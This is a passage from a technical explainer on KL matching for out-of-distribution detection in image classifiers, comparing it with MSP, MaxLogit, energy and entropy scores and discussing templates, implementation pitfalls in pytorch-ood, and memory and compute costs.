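Whether this is a fault depends on which inputs produce such predictions. An unfamiliar object might have one feature that the network associates with huskies and none that it associates with malamutes, and the high score is then useful. But an unusually clear photograph of a husky could produce the same prediction, and the high score would then wrongly suggest that an ID image is OOD. The effect is limited to classes with low average confidence. A completely certain prediction of "fire engine" scores only 0.04, whether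 or not the photograph shows one.

A template records only an average, so it doesn't show how common predictions like C are among real huskies. The husky template above could come from a group in which every prediction looks like A, or from one in which 15% look like C and the other 85% give husky and malamute about 0.48 and 0.47. In the second group, the confident predictions would score 0.50 and the rest about 0.01.

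An average is still the best single summary for this score. For any alternative template q,

mean of KL(p_i || q) = mean of KL(p_i || d_k) + KL(d_k || q)

where the means run over the predictions p_i in group k. The last term is zero only when q equals d_k, so no other template brings the group's mean divergence lower. What remains is the variation within the group, which a single template per class cannot remove.

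### Which distribution comes first?

Hendrycks and colleagues put the new prediction first and the template second. Reversing them gives a different detector. With KL(d_k || p) and the same minimum over templates, the scores of B, C and D change as follows:

| Input | KL(p \|\| d_k) | KL(d_k \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|
| B, husky or fire engine | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| C, very sure husky | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| D, almost undecided | 0.90 | 0.54 |

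Reversing the KL divergence makes C, the confident husky prediction, the most suspicious of the three instead of the least. The reversed form weights each term by the template's probability. The husky template has 40% for malamute and C has only 1%, so that term adds 1.48 nats to C's score. Reversing can also change which template is nearest. B is now closest to the fire engine template, although its top class is husky.

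The reversed divergence also grows without bound as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero, even for a class that the classifier usually picks with 96% confidence. Trained networks often give ID inputs a top probability very close to 1, so the reversed score would raise many false alarms. In the original order, a prediction that gives class j probability 1 scores at most −log d_j(j).

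Short descriptions of the method can leave the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence unclear. For example, *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods* (Krumpl, 2024) describes KL matching as the minimum KL divergence "between" the softmax output and the "mean class-conditional distribution". This wording also leaves unclear whether "class" means the predicted class or the true one.

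### What the public code computes

The open-source Python library pytorch-ood, a collection of OOD detectors, includes a public implementation of KL matching, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.klmatching*. Like the original formula, it uses the prediction as the first argument of the KL divergence, but it differs in two ways.

The library compares each prediction only with the template of its predicted class, instead of taking the minimum over all templates. This can never lower a score, and it leaves most scores unchanged because the predicted class's template is usually the nearest. In the example above, A, B and C keep their scores, but D's would rise from 0.90 to 1.78 nats. D's top class is fire engine, with 28%, so the library would compare it with the fire engine template. The original formula uses the husky template, which is closer to D's spread-out prediction because its own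 probabilities are more spread out.

If the score is the minimum divergence over all class templates, one vague template can make vague predictions of any class look fairly normal. The library's version compares each prediction only with the template of its predicted class. This helps if images vaguely predicted to be fire engines are mostly OOD, but hurts if they are mostly poor photographs of real fire engines.

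The other difference is that the library groups validation inputs by the labels the user supplies. Its fitting function requires a label for every input, although the library's description repeats that the method needs no class labels for the validation set. An older release of pytorch-ood computes the predicted classes in this function but never uses them. If a user supplies the true labels, the template for husky becomes the average over photographs of huskies, including those the classifier assigned to another class.

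Grouping by true label instead of predicted class hardly matters for two lookalike classes. It matters more for rare but gross mistakes, because they raise template entries that would otherwise be close to zero. Suppose the classifier confidently mistakes 5% of fire engine photographs for teapots. Grouping by true label then raises the teapot entry in the fire engine template from 0.02 to about 0.07. If a prediction puts 40% on teapot, that class's contribution to the KL divergence falls from 1.20 nats to 0.72. Users can restore the original grouping by passing the predicted classes to the function instead of the labels.

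Two papers that both report results for "KL matching" may therefore have computed different scores, and a reader needs the code to know which.

### Zeros and missing classes

The softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic no template contains a zero. But computers round very small probabilities to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a class's logit is about 100 below the top one. In the 16-bit format that many networks use to save memory, a gap of about 17 is enough.

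A zero in the prediction should add nothing to the score, because p log p approaches zero as p does. The formula in pytorch-ood has no special case for this, so it multiplies zero by the logarithm of zero, and the score for the whole input becomes "not a number". That value is never greater than any threshold, so a detector that flags high scores would let the input through. If only the template contains a zero, the score is infinite.

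An implementer can skip the zero entries of the prediction and mix a little of the uniform distribution into each template:

d'_k(j) = (1 − ε) d_k(j) + ε/K

With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 classes, no score can exceed log(100,000), or about 11.5 nats, and the mixture raises no score by more than about 0.01. But it also reduces the penalty for putting probability on classes that are unlikely under the template. The score relies heavily on that penalty, so ε should be small.

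A class can also lack a template. This happens under the original grouping when the classifier never predicts the class on the held-out inputs, and under pytorch-ood's grouping when the supplied labels don't include it. The average of an empty group is undefined, so the code has to handle these classes separately.

When the score is the minimum over all templates, the simplest solution is to leave the missing template out. Inputs of that class must then match some other template. If the teapot template were missing from the example, a prediction of teapot with complete certainty would score 3.91 nats instead of 0.06, and the detector would reject nearly every good photograph of a teapot. A missing malamute template would have a smaller effect because the husky template already gives malamute substantial probability. A completely certain malamute prediction would score 0.92 instead of 0.56.

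pytorch-ood has no other template to fall back on, so it raises an error when the classifier predicts a class without a fitted template. Because it scores inputs in batches, one such input stops the scoring of the whole batch. An error is at least easier to notice than a class whose inputs the detector always rejects. An operator can fix either problem by collecting more ID inputs until every class has a group. If that is impractical, the operator can give the class a stand-in template, such as one with 90% of the probability on the class itself and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, but that confidence is guessed rather than measured.

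## How does KL matching differ from maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy scores?

Unlike MSP, MaxLogit and energy, KL matching depends on which classes share the probability. MaxLogit and energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect KL matching or MSP. Under MSP, a prediction looks most in-distribution when one class has all the probability, while under KL matching it does so when it equals a template.

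### Which classes share the probability

In the four-class example, inputs A (husky or malamute) and B (husky or fire engine) have the same probabilities in a different order, so both have an MSP of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.88. If their logits also differ only in order, MaxLogit and energy cannot separate them either. Each of these scores is computed from a maximum or a sum over all classes, so it does not depend on their order. KL matching separates A from B, with scores of 0 and 0.96, because it compares each class's probability with the template's entry for that class.

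Some refinements of the simpler scores use part of this information. A detector with a separate MSP threshold for each predicted class can accept an image classified as a husky with 55% confidence and reject one classified as a teapot with the same confidence. But the classifier labels both A and B as huskies, so the same threshold applies to both.

*TriScore* (2026) corrects energy for persistent differences between classes. It subtracts each class's average logit over ID inputs from that class's logit, then computes energy as usual. The score then depends on which class has which logit, so A and B can get different scores if malamute and fire engine have different average logits. But the method corrects each class separately and doesn't account for which classes the classifier tends to confuse.

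Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, do use pairs of classes, but for a different task. They want to find ID inputs that the classifier has labelled wrongly. Their score, REL-U, is

s(x) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i(x) p_j(x)

The weight d_ij sets how much the score increases when classes i and j share probability. If every weight between different classes is 1, the score becomes 1 − Σ_k p_k², which, like entropy, does not depend on which classes hold the probability. REL-U instead sets the weights from examples of right and wrong predictions. A pair of classes gets a large weight if they share probability more in the wrong predictions than in the right ones. REL-U had the lowest FPR95 in 11 of 20 experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

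The same class information can lead to opposite rankings for misclassification detection and OOD detection. A classifier that splits its probability between husky and malamute often picks the wrong one, so REL-U would probably give that pair a large weight and rate A as risky. Husky and fire engine rarely share probability even in wrong predictions, so REL-U might rate B as safe. KL matching reverses this ranking because a split between two sled dogs is normal for an ID photograph. An operator who wants to catch both mislabelled dogs and unfamiliar objects can't rely on just one of these scores.

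Class identity helps with OOD detection only when OOD inputs produce unusual combinations of classes. A breed of sled dog that the classifier never learned could easily produce A's prediction and a KL matching score of zero. *CORE* (2026) describes a "blind spot" shared by MSP, MaxLogit and energy, which miss OOD inputs that produce confident logits because they use only the part of the internal features that the final layer passes on. KL matching is computed from the same logits, so like the other scores, it can't distinguish an OOD input from an ID input with identical logits.

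### The level of the logits

Adding a constant c to every logit raises MaxLogit and energy by c but leaves p(x) unchanged, because the factor exp(c) cancels in the softmax. MSP, entropy and KL matching therefore stay the same.

A short derivation links three of the scores:

log MSP = log [exp(max_k z_k) / Σ_k exp(z_k)] = MaxLogit − Energy

Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue that MSP is a biased score and unsuitable for OOD detection. MaxLogit and energy both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Their conclusion is too strong, because what remains after the subtraction is the top logit's lead over the rest, which is also a useful signal.

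The identity also shows how far apart MaxLogit and energy can be. Rearranged, it gives Energy = MaxLogit − log MSP. MSP is at least 1/K and at most 1, so

MaxLogit ≤ Energy ≤ MaxLogit + log K

The gap reaches its upper limit when all K logits are equal. This limit is 2.3 with 10 classes, 6.9 with 1,000 and 9.2 with 10,000. The gap is small for confident predictions, whatever the value of K. For example, it is 0.1 at an MSP of 0.9.

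If two inputs have the same top logit, energy ranks the less confident one as more in-distribution, which is the reverse of MSP. This helps when an in-distribution image has high logits for several similar classes. A husky image with three sled-dog logits of 15 has an energy of about 16.1, which is 1.1 above its MaxLogit. But an OOD image with a top logit of 10 and 999 other logits of 5 gains more, about 2.0, because energy sums over all the classes.

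The next table assigns logits to inputs A, B and C, and adds input E, whose logits are each 5 lower than A's. The logits are in the order husky, malamute, fire engine, teapot. Low MSP, MaxLogit and energy scores suggest an OOD input, as do high entropy and KL matching scores.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Entropy | MaxLogit | Energy | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.40, 9.08, 6.49, 6.09 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 9.40 | 10.00 | 0 |
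| B | 9.40, 6.49, 9.08, 6.09 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 9.40 | 10.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 9.97, 5.39, 5.39, 5.39 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| E | 4.40, 4.08, 1.49, 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 0 |

Of the four scores, only KL matching separates A from B, while only MaxLogit and energy separate A from E. If E is a photograph of an unfamiliar object that faintly resembles a sled dog, KL matching scores it as a perfect match for the husky template.

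*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a similar pair of inputs for three classes. One has logits of 0.56, −0.98 and −0.98, the other has logits of 0.98, −0.63 and −0.50, and both have an MSP of 0.70. Adding 0.42 to each of the first input's logits nearly produces the second input's logits, so KL matching would hardly separate the two inputs either.

### Does the softmax discard anything useful?

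Input E shows what KL matching could miss, but not how often real OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in this way. The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so adding the same constant to all of an input's logits would not change the loss, even if the constant differed between inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) calls this an extra degree of freedom in the logits and uses it to interpret energy as the logarithm of the input's probability density, up to a constant. Ordinary classifiers are not trained in a way that would make this interpretation accurate.

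Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training still raises the energy of ID inputs (in the sign convention where higher means more in-distribution). We can check this for a single training step, treating the logits as free to move. The step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is that class's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The resulting change in energy is proportional to

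p_y − Σ_k p_k²

This is never negative when the correct class is also the top class, so their argument holds for inputs that the classifier classifies correctly. But the step widens the gap between the top logit and the others without changing the average of all the logits.

This matters because the softmax discards only the average. Given p(x), we can recover how far each logit lies above or below the average logit:

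z_k − mean(z) = log p_k − mean(log p)

MaxLogit is therefore the average logit, which the softmax discards, plus the top logit's height above that average, which p(x) preserves.

Measurements in *Revisiting Logit Distributions* suggest that the maximum logit separates ID from OOD images mainly by how far the top logit stands above the average. On CIFAR-10 images, a CIFAR-10 network had a mean top logit of 9.02, and its other logits averaged −0.12. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 5.51 and 0.84. The average over all ten logits was therefore 0.79 for the ID images and 1.31 for the house numbers. The OOD images had the higher average, and their top logit was 3.5 lower only because it stood out less from the rest. The average logit was also higher on OOD images in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to class names. A pure shift like the one from A to E does not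 resemble these typical cases, although individual images may vary.

So KL matching loses less through the softmax than the constant-shift argument suggests. But it makes little use of some of the information that remains in p(x), because it weights each class's term by the predicted probability. Suppose the classifier in the four-class example confidently predicts "fire engine" for two inputs. The other three logits are 12 below the top one for the first input and 9 below it for the second. If both sets of logits average zero, MaxLogit is 9.00 for the first input and 6.75 for the second. The KL matching scores are nearly equal, at 0.041 and 0.039, and the weaker prediction looks slightly more normal. MSP ranks the two inputs in the same order as MaxLogit.

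Using the level of the logits does not guarantee better detection. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score had a higher average AUROC than MSP over six OOD sets but a lower AUROC on two of them. Its AUROC was 91.0% on house numbers, compared with 91.9% for MSP, and 85.2% on Textures, compared with 88.5% for MSP.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network so that its energy would track the density of the images. MSP was still a better detector than energy on all four OOD sets they tried. On images of house numbers, for example, the AUROC was 89% for MSP and 67% for energy. Although this network differs from an ordinary classifier, the result shows that even energy trained to track image density can be a weaker OOD signal than the shape of the predicted class distribution.

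### Certainty or typicality

MSP ranks C, the husky classified with very high confidence, as more in-distribution than A, the ordinary husky, and KL matching reverses the order. The outputs that the two scores treat as most in-distribution differ substantially only for classes with low average confidence, so the choice between the scores matters most for classifiers with many lookalike classes.

MSP makes the better assumption if predictions like C come mostly from ID photographs, and KL matching does if they come mostly from OOD inputs. An operator can check the ID side without any OOD data by measuring how often held-out ID images get near-certain predictions in classes where confidence is usually low. If this is common, KL matching will raise false alarms on those images.

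Liu and colleagues note that neural networks can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from the training data, which is one reason to distrust extreme confidence. If an input moves further away and the top logit's lead keeps growing, MSP approaches 1. In this case, MaxLogit and energy depend on the value of the top logit. If it keeps rising, both scores rise without limit, and the input eventually looks more in-distribution than any real photograph. If it falls, they can flag the input even though MSP does not.

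The KL matching score levels off in both cases, approaching 0.60 if the predicted class is husky and 0.04 if it is fire engine. KL matching might therefore flag the input predicted as husky, but it would miss the one predicted as fire engine.

Grathwohl and colleagues discuss a similar problem with probability density. A high density doesn't prove that an input is ordinary, because some high-density points almost never appear in random samples. In a standard normal distribution with 512 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 22.6 away from it, in a region called the typical set.

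They therefore tried scoring images by how steeply the log density changes around them, because they expected it to change quickly outside the typical set. For their network and an earlier energy-based model, this detected OOD images much better than the density did. KL matching applies a much simpler version of the idea to predictions. A prediction that assigns all its probability to "husky" is the most extreme possible for that class, but ID huskies may seldom produce it.

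### Photographs with several labels

Classifiers that can give one photograph several labels usually turn each logit into a separate probability with a sigmoid function. KL matching does not suit them because it needs probabilities that add up to one. Its templates also depend on each input having one predicted class. Building a template for every combination of labels would require over a million templates for just 20 classes.

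MaxLogit works unchanged on a multi-label classifier, but MSP requires a softmax that the classifier was not trained with, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose a classifier with 20 labels gives person, dog and car each a probability near 100% for a photograph, with logits of 6 for those three labels and −6 for the rest. A softmax gives each of the three only about a third of the probability. If an OOD photograph has one logit of 0 and the rest at −6, the classifier gives its top label a probability of just 50%, but a softmax gives that label 95.5%. MaxLogit ranks the two photographs correctly, with scores of 6 and 0.

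Hendrycks and colleagues trained one multi-label classifier on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and another on MS-COCO, which has 80. Both datasets contain images of everyday scenes. They tested the classifiers with OOD images from 20 other classes, including dolphin, sunflower and croissant.

| ID set | AUROC, MSP with an added softmax | AUROC, average logit | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
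| PASCAL VOC | 74.2% | 47.9% | 90.9% |
| MS-COCO | 70.7% | 55.5% | 90.3% |

MaxLogit beats MSP by 17 to 20 points, compared with 2 points on ImageNet-1K. Part of the reason may be that with sigmoid training, a logit of zero always means a probability of 50%, so adding a constant to all the logits changes the probabilities and the loss. But even here the average logit was nearly useless as a detector, and detection depended on whether at least one label had a high logit.

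### Street scenes and other uses

With a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel of an image, MSP and MaxLogit can mark the part of a street scene that shows something unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues used two street-scene tests of their own and two older ones. On the older tests, MaxLogit raised the AUROC from 87.0% to 92.0% for Lost and Found, which contains small hazards on the road, and from 73.8% to 78.0% for Road Anomaly.

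They did not test KL matching on these scenes, although the mathematics allows it. Each pixel has its own softmax distribution, so one could average the predictions for pixels with each label, such as "road" or "car", and use the averages as templates. The pytorch-ood library marks its KL matching detector as unsuitable for segmentation, and the code returns one score for each item in a batch. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* marks MaxLogit as suitable, and that code takes the maximum over classes at every position in the image. A programmer could still use KL matching for segmentation by passing it each pixel as a separate input.

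However, KL matching would probably raise false alarms at the edges between objects. A pixel on the border of a car may get 50% for road and 50% for car. Most road and car pixels are not on borders, so each class's template would give the other class very little probability. If each template gives its own class 95% and the other class 1%, the border pixel scores about 1.6, well above input B's score. MaxLogit is less prone to this problem because the top logit doesn't necessarily drop at an edge.

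KL matching could also work with CLIP and similar models, for which the operator supplies the class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe a score for such models, MCM, that applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names. This produces the single probability distribution that KL matching requires. But changing the list of names changes that distribution, so the operator would have to rebuild the KL matching templates each time, whereas MaxLogit and MCM can use a new list immediately.

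## How much data, memory and computation do the templates need?

A classifier with K classes needs K templates with K entries each, so 20 times as many classes means 400 times as many entries. With a fixed number of held-out images per class, the number of images grows only 20-fold.

Each prediction covers all K classes, so every image in the husky group contributes to every entry in the husky template, however many classes there are. But the average entry gets smaller as K grows, because the entries must add up to one. If the classifier gives the class it picks a probability of 70% on average, the remaining entries average 0.0003 with 1,000 classes and 0.000014 with the 21,841 classes of the full ImageNet-21K.

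### Why small entries need more images

KL matching takes the logarithm of each template entry, so the error in the score depends on the ratio of the estimated entry to the true average. If the estimate for class j is too small by a factor of f, that class's contribution to the score rises by p_j log f.

A template's entry for its own class is easy to estimate. Suppose the top probabilities in the husky group average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 5 images is typically off by about 0.09. An estimate of 0.46 instead of 0.55 would change the husky entry's contribution to an ordinary husky image's score by about 0.1 nats.

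An entry for an occasional lookalike is much harder to estimate. Suppose 1 in 50 predictions in the husky group gives wolf a probability of 0.30, and the others give it 0.0001. The true average is 0.0061. A sample of 5 images has a 90% chance of including none with the higher probability, and the estimate is then 0.0001, about 60 times too small. If the sample includes one, the estimate is about 0.06, or 10 times too large.

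For the next husky photograph that gets a wolf probability of 0.30, the wolf class should contribute 1.17 nats to the KL divergence. With the underestimated entry it contributes 2.40 nats, enough to make an ID image look very suspicious. This particular error affects few images, but a class can have many occasional lookalikes. More data helps slowly. The chance that the sample contains no husky photographs of this unusual kind is still 36% with 50 images and falls to 2% with 200.

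Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into each template limits the damage by capping the score, but for a fixed share, the cap rises with the number of classes, K. With a 1% share, the highest possible score is 11.5 nats for 1,000 classes and 14.6 for 21,841.

### Rare classes and classes the classifier never picks

Some templates will have far fewer images than the average. If 5,000 random images are equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 predicted classes, on average about 7 classes will have no images and about 34 will have just one. To expect fewer than one empty class among K classes, an operator needs an average of more than log K images per class. This requirement grows slowly, from about 7 for 1,000 classes to 10 for 21,841.

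Classifiers don't predict all classes equally often. A class with a very similar but more common neighbour may rarely get the highest probability, and some classes are also rare in the data. If the classifier predicts a class once in 100,000 inputs, a random sample needs about 5 million inputs to supply 50 for that class's template. An operator can search for images of a rare class instead, but an image counts towards the template only if the classifier predicts that class.

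A template built from one image is the model's prediction for that image. If the image is blurred and the prediction is vague, the template is vague too and can make other vague predictions look normal.

A research script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, stores a template of zeros for any class with no images. The divergence from any prediction to such a template is infinite, so it is never the minimum, and the class is in effect left out.

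### Templates from training images

The training set is an obvious source of images because it is large and known to be ID. The Hugging Face script is set up to use 200,000 random ImageNet training images, or about 200 per class. However, the network is more confident on these images than on new images of the same classes, because training has raised the probability of their correct class and a large network partly memorises them.

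In the resulting templates, the own-class entries are too large and the other entries are too small. Suppose this changes the husky template in the four-class example from 0.55, 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.75, 0.22, 0.02 and 0.01, and makes the malamute template more confident in the same way. Input A, the ordinary husky, now scores 0.09 instead of 0. Input C, the unusually confident one, scores 0.21 instead of 0.50. The templates no longer describe the classifier's behavior on new ID images, and the score becomes more like MSP, which treats higher confidence as evidence that an input is ID.

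Lee and Kang roughly measured the effect by comparing their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with the published OpenOOD results for the same network. Their templates came from training images, while OpenOOD's came from validation images.

| OOD group | AUROC, training templates | AUROC, validation templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 75.16% | 76.64% | −1.48 |
| Far-OOD | 86.30% | 87.60% | −1.30 |

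They attribute both differences to the templates. This is plausible for the near-OOD sets, because their results for MSP, MaxLogit and energy match OpenOOD's to within 0.02 points. The difference also changes the ranking. MSP has an AUROC of 76.0% in both sets of results, and KL matching scores higher than MSP with validation templates but lower with training templates.

On the far-OOD sets, MSP, MaxLogit and energy are also about 0.67 points lower than in OpenOOD, although they use no templates. That leaves about 0.6 points that could be due to the templates. Lee and Kang suggest that the shared drop comes from the make-up of the far-OOD sets. One difference is that they tested on all 17,632 OpenImage-O images, while OpenOOD had set 1,763 of them aside for tuning. This difference alone probably didn't cause the drop. Lowering the average over three sets by 0.67 points would take a 2-point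 fall in AUROC on OpenImage-O, and for that the extra tenth of the images would need an AUROC 20 points below the rest.

The comparison covers one network, and the two kinds of template came from separate implementations, so other differences in the code could have contributed. Still, more data did not make up for using training images. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, while the ID validation set in OpenOOD has about 5.

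Reusing the validation images as ID test inputs could make the score look better than it is, because an image that helped build a template can't look very unusual compared with it. In a template averaged over n images, each entry is at least 1/n of the probability that the classifier assigns to that class for any one of them. None of those images can therefore score above log n, which is 1.6 nats for 5 images, whereas a new image has no such limit.

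According to its published design, OpenOOD avoids this overlap. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and used the other 45,000 as ID test images, so the advantage of validation templates shouldn't come from testing on the same images used to build them.

### Is the cost prohibitive with tens of thousands of classes?

KL matching compares each prediction with K templates of K entries each, where K is the number of classes, so the computation grows with the square of K. In *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023) accept this for 1,000 classes but expect it to become "prohibitive" with tens of thousands, and propose a learned replacement for the templates.

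They are right about the growth rate, but whether the requirements are prohibitive depends on what else the system has to compute. The table below assumes 32-bit numbers. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, and a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion of them to process an image.

| Classes | Memory for templates | Multiply-adds per input | Compared with a ResNet-50 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
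| 1,000 (ImageNet-1K) | 4 MB | 1 million | 0.03% |
| 10,450 (ImageNet-21K-P) | 0.44 GB | 109 million | 3% |
| 21,841 (full ImageNet-21K) | 1.9 GB | 477 million | 12% |
| 100,000 | 40 GB | 10 billion | 250% |

With 21,841 classes, KL matching adds only about an eighth to the arithmetic of a ResNet-50. At about 63,000 classes, comparing the templates takes as much arithmetic as running the network. Smaller networks reach that point with fewer classes. MobileNetV3-Large, designed for phones, needs only about 0.2 billion multiply-adds per image, so at 21,841 classes the template comparison would take twice as much arithmetic as the network itself.

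Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. A ResNet-50 with 21,841 outputs has about 68 million weights, which take up 0.27 GB, so the templates need seven times as much space as the classifier. A system that scores one image at a time also has to read all the templates for each image. This takes about 38 milliseconds at 50 GB per second, a plausible speed for a laptop's main memory, and about 2 milliseconds on a graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second. Scoring images in batches reduces the reading time per image, because the system can read the templates once for the whole batch.

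Poor code can make KL matching seem much slower than it is. The Hugging Face script computes each divergence with a separate call to a Python function, so scoring 50,000 images against 1,000 templates takes 50 million calls. A single matrix multiplication can compute all the cross-entropies. The script leaves KL matching out of its default list of detectors, possibly because this implementation is slow.

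The templates only have to be built once. With 50 images for each of 21,841 classes, the classifier must process about 1.1 million images, fewer than the ImageNet-1K training set contains. Storing all their predictions would take about 95 GB, and the fitting function in pytorch-ood expects all the logits at once. A programmer can avoid storing them all by keeping a running total for each template and discarding each prediction after adding it. Finding 1.1 million held-out images and confirming that they are ID is likely to take more effort than storing the predictions or computing the templates.

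### What cheaper versions save and lose

The pytorch-ood library compares each input only with the predicted class's template. With 21,841 classes, this cuts the arithmetic from 477 million multiply-adds per input to 21,841. The full table must still be stored, but each input needs only one 87 KB template, so the rest can stay in slower storage.

This version raises the scores of some vague predictions and depends entirely on one estimated template. If the husky template is missing an occasional lookalike, the original minimum might still come from another template that fits the image, but this version uses only the husky template.

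A detector can avoid most of the computation and still make exactly the same decisions as the original method by checking the predicted class's template first. If the divergence from that template is below the threshold, the minimum over all templates must be too, so the detector can accept the input and skip the rest. Only the other inputs need the full comparison. With 21,841 classes, if 10% of inputs need it, the average is about 48 million multiply-adds per input, or 1% of a ResNet-50 pass.

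Storing the logarithms of the table's entries as 16-bit numbers halves its memory use to 0.95 GB and changes the scores by less than 0.01 nats, as long as no entry is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁴. Storing the probabilities themselves in 16 bits would be much worse, because the smallest ones would round to zero.

A larger saving comes from storing only the m largest entries of each template and giving all the others one shared value, r_k. This value is the leftover probability divided by K − m, so the template still adds up to one. The cross-entropy then becomes

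−log r_k + Σ_j p_j [log r_k − log d_k(j)], summed over the m stored classes

Storing only 100 entries per template, along with their class indices, shrinks the table for 21,841 classes from 1.9 GB to about 17 MB. A full comparison then takes about 2 million multiply-adds. The shared value for the missing entries is essential, because replacing them with zeros would give nearly every input an infinite score.

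This version loses the difference between unlikely and almost impossible classes. Suppose the 100 stored entries contain 98% of a template's probability. The shared value for each of the other classes is then about 0.0000009. If a class with a true entry of 0.0001 was narrowly left out of the stored entries, an ID image scores about 1.4 nats too high when the classifier assigns that class a probability of 0.30. If the class's true entry is one in a billion, an image with the same assigned probability scores about 2 nats too low.

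With 5 or even 50 images per template, however, many of the discarded entries were already poor estimates. Replacing them with a shared value removes a lot of noise but also some real information, and only a test on the specific classifier can show which matters more for AUROC.

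## What if the reference is the uniform distribution or the class frequencies?

A fixed reference distribution avoids the cost of estimating and storing templates. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The divergence of a prediction from it is

KL(p || u) = Σ_k p_k log(K p_k) = log K − H(p)

Because log K is the same for every input, this divergence ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. A detector that flags high-entropy predictions is therefore a class-distribution score with a uniform reference, and it needs no ID data or stored table.

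In KL matching, a prediction far from every template looks OOD, because the templates represent the classifier's typical outputs for ID inputs. With a uniform reference, a prediction far from the reference looks ID instead, because a classifier would output the uniform distribution if nothing in the input favored any class. The divergence from uniform is largest, at log K, when the prediction puts all its probability on one class.

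Swapping the two distributions gives a different score:

KL(u || p) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k − log K = Energy − mean(z) − log K

Every class now has equal weight, however improbable it is, so the score grows without limit as the smallest probabilities approach zero. The last expression shows that this score is energy minus the average logit, up to a constant. If the average logit varies little between inputs, the score should perform much like energy. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the score on seven networks trained on subsets of ImageNet-1K. Its average AUROC was within 0.15 points of energy's for each network.

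### How the number of classes affects entropy

Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy is about

H = 0.20 + 0.05 log(K − 1)

If a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the entropy of its prediction is 0.31 nats with 10 classes and 0.66 with 10,000, although the MSP is 0.95 in both cases. The maximum possible entropy, log K for K classes, grows faster, from 2.3 to 9.2 nats, so the prediction's entropy falls from 13% of the maximum to 7%. Dividing entropy by log K therefore does not make thresholds comparable between classifiers with different numbers of classes.

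As with MSP, a change shared by all inputs does not affect AUROC. More importantly, entropy can separate inputs with equal MSP, and the separation grows with K. Suppose two inputs each have a top probability of 0.60. For one, the classifier puts the remaining 0.40 on a single lookalike class, and entropy is 0.67 for any K. For the other, it spreads the 0.40 evenly over all remaining classes, and entropy is 1.55 with 10 classes and 3.44 with 1,000. If the classifier tends to split probability between a few lookalikes for ID photographs and spread it widely for OOD photographs, entropy should beat MSP, and by more when K is large.

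The measured differences fit this pattern. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), entropy had the higher AUROC of the two scores on all six versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, by 0.15 to 0.54 points, with CIFAR-100 images and house numbers as the OOD sets. In *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023), entropy led by 0.8 to 2.6 points on six ImageNet-1K classifiers. The networks and OOD sets differ between the two studies, so K may not be the cause of the larger lead on ImageNet-1K.

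Entropy and MSP both belong to a larger family, the Rényi entropies:

H_α(p) = log(Σ_k p_k^α) / (1 − α)

The order α controls how much the small probabilities matter. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary (Shannon) entropy. As α grows without limit, it approaches −log MSP. The table gives the values for the prediction with 0.95 on the top class.

| Order α | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 10,000 |
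|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 6.30 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Infinite (−log MSP) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The many classes with tiny probabilities barely affect the score at orders above 1 but can dominate it at orders below 1. Truncated Rényi entropy limits their effect by summing over only the M most probable classes. At order 1/2 with 10,000 classes, keeping the top 100 lowers the value from 6.30 to 0.36. The choice of M therefore matters much more at low orders than at high ones.

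### GradNorm combines the uniform reference with the size of the features

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm. It starts from KL(u || p) but uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the divergence would change if the network's weights changed. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of the gradient for all the weights in the final layer. A short derivation reduces this to a simple product:

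1. The derivative of KL(u || p) with respect to the logit z_j is p_j − 1/K.
2. The final layer computes z_j = Σ_i w_ij h_i + b_j, where the h_i are the internal features. The derivative with respect to the weight w_ij is therefore h_i (p_j − 1/K).
3. The sum of the absolute values over all i and j splits into two factors:

S_GradNorm(x) = (Σ_i |h_i|) × (Σ_j |p_j − 1/K|)

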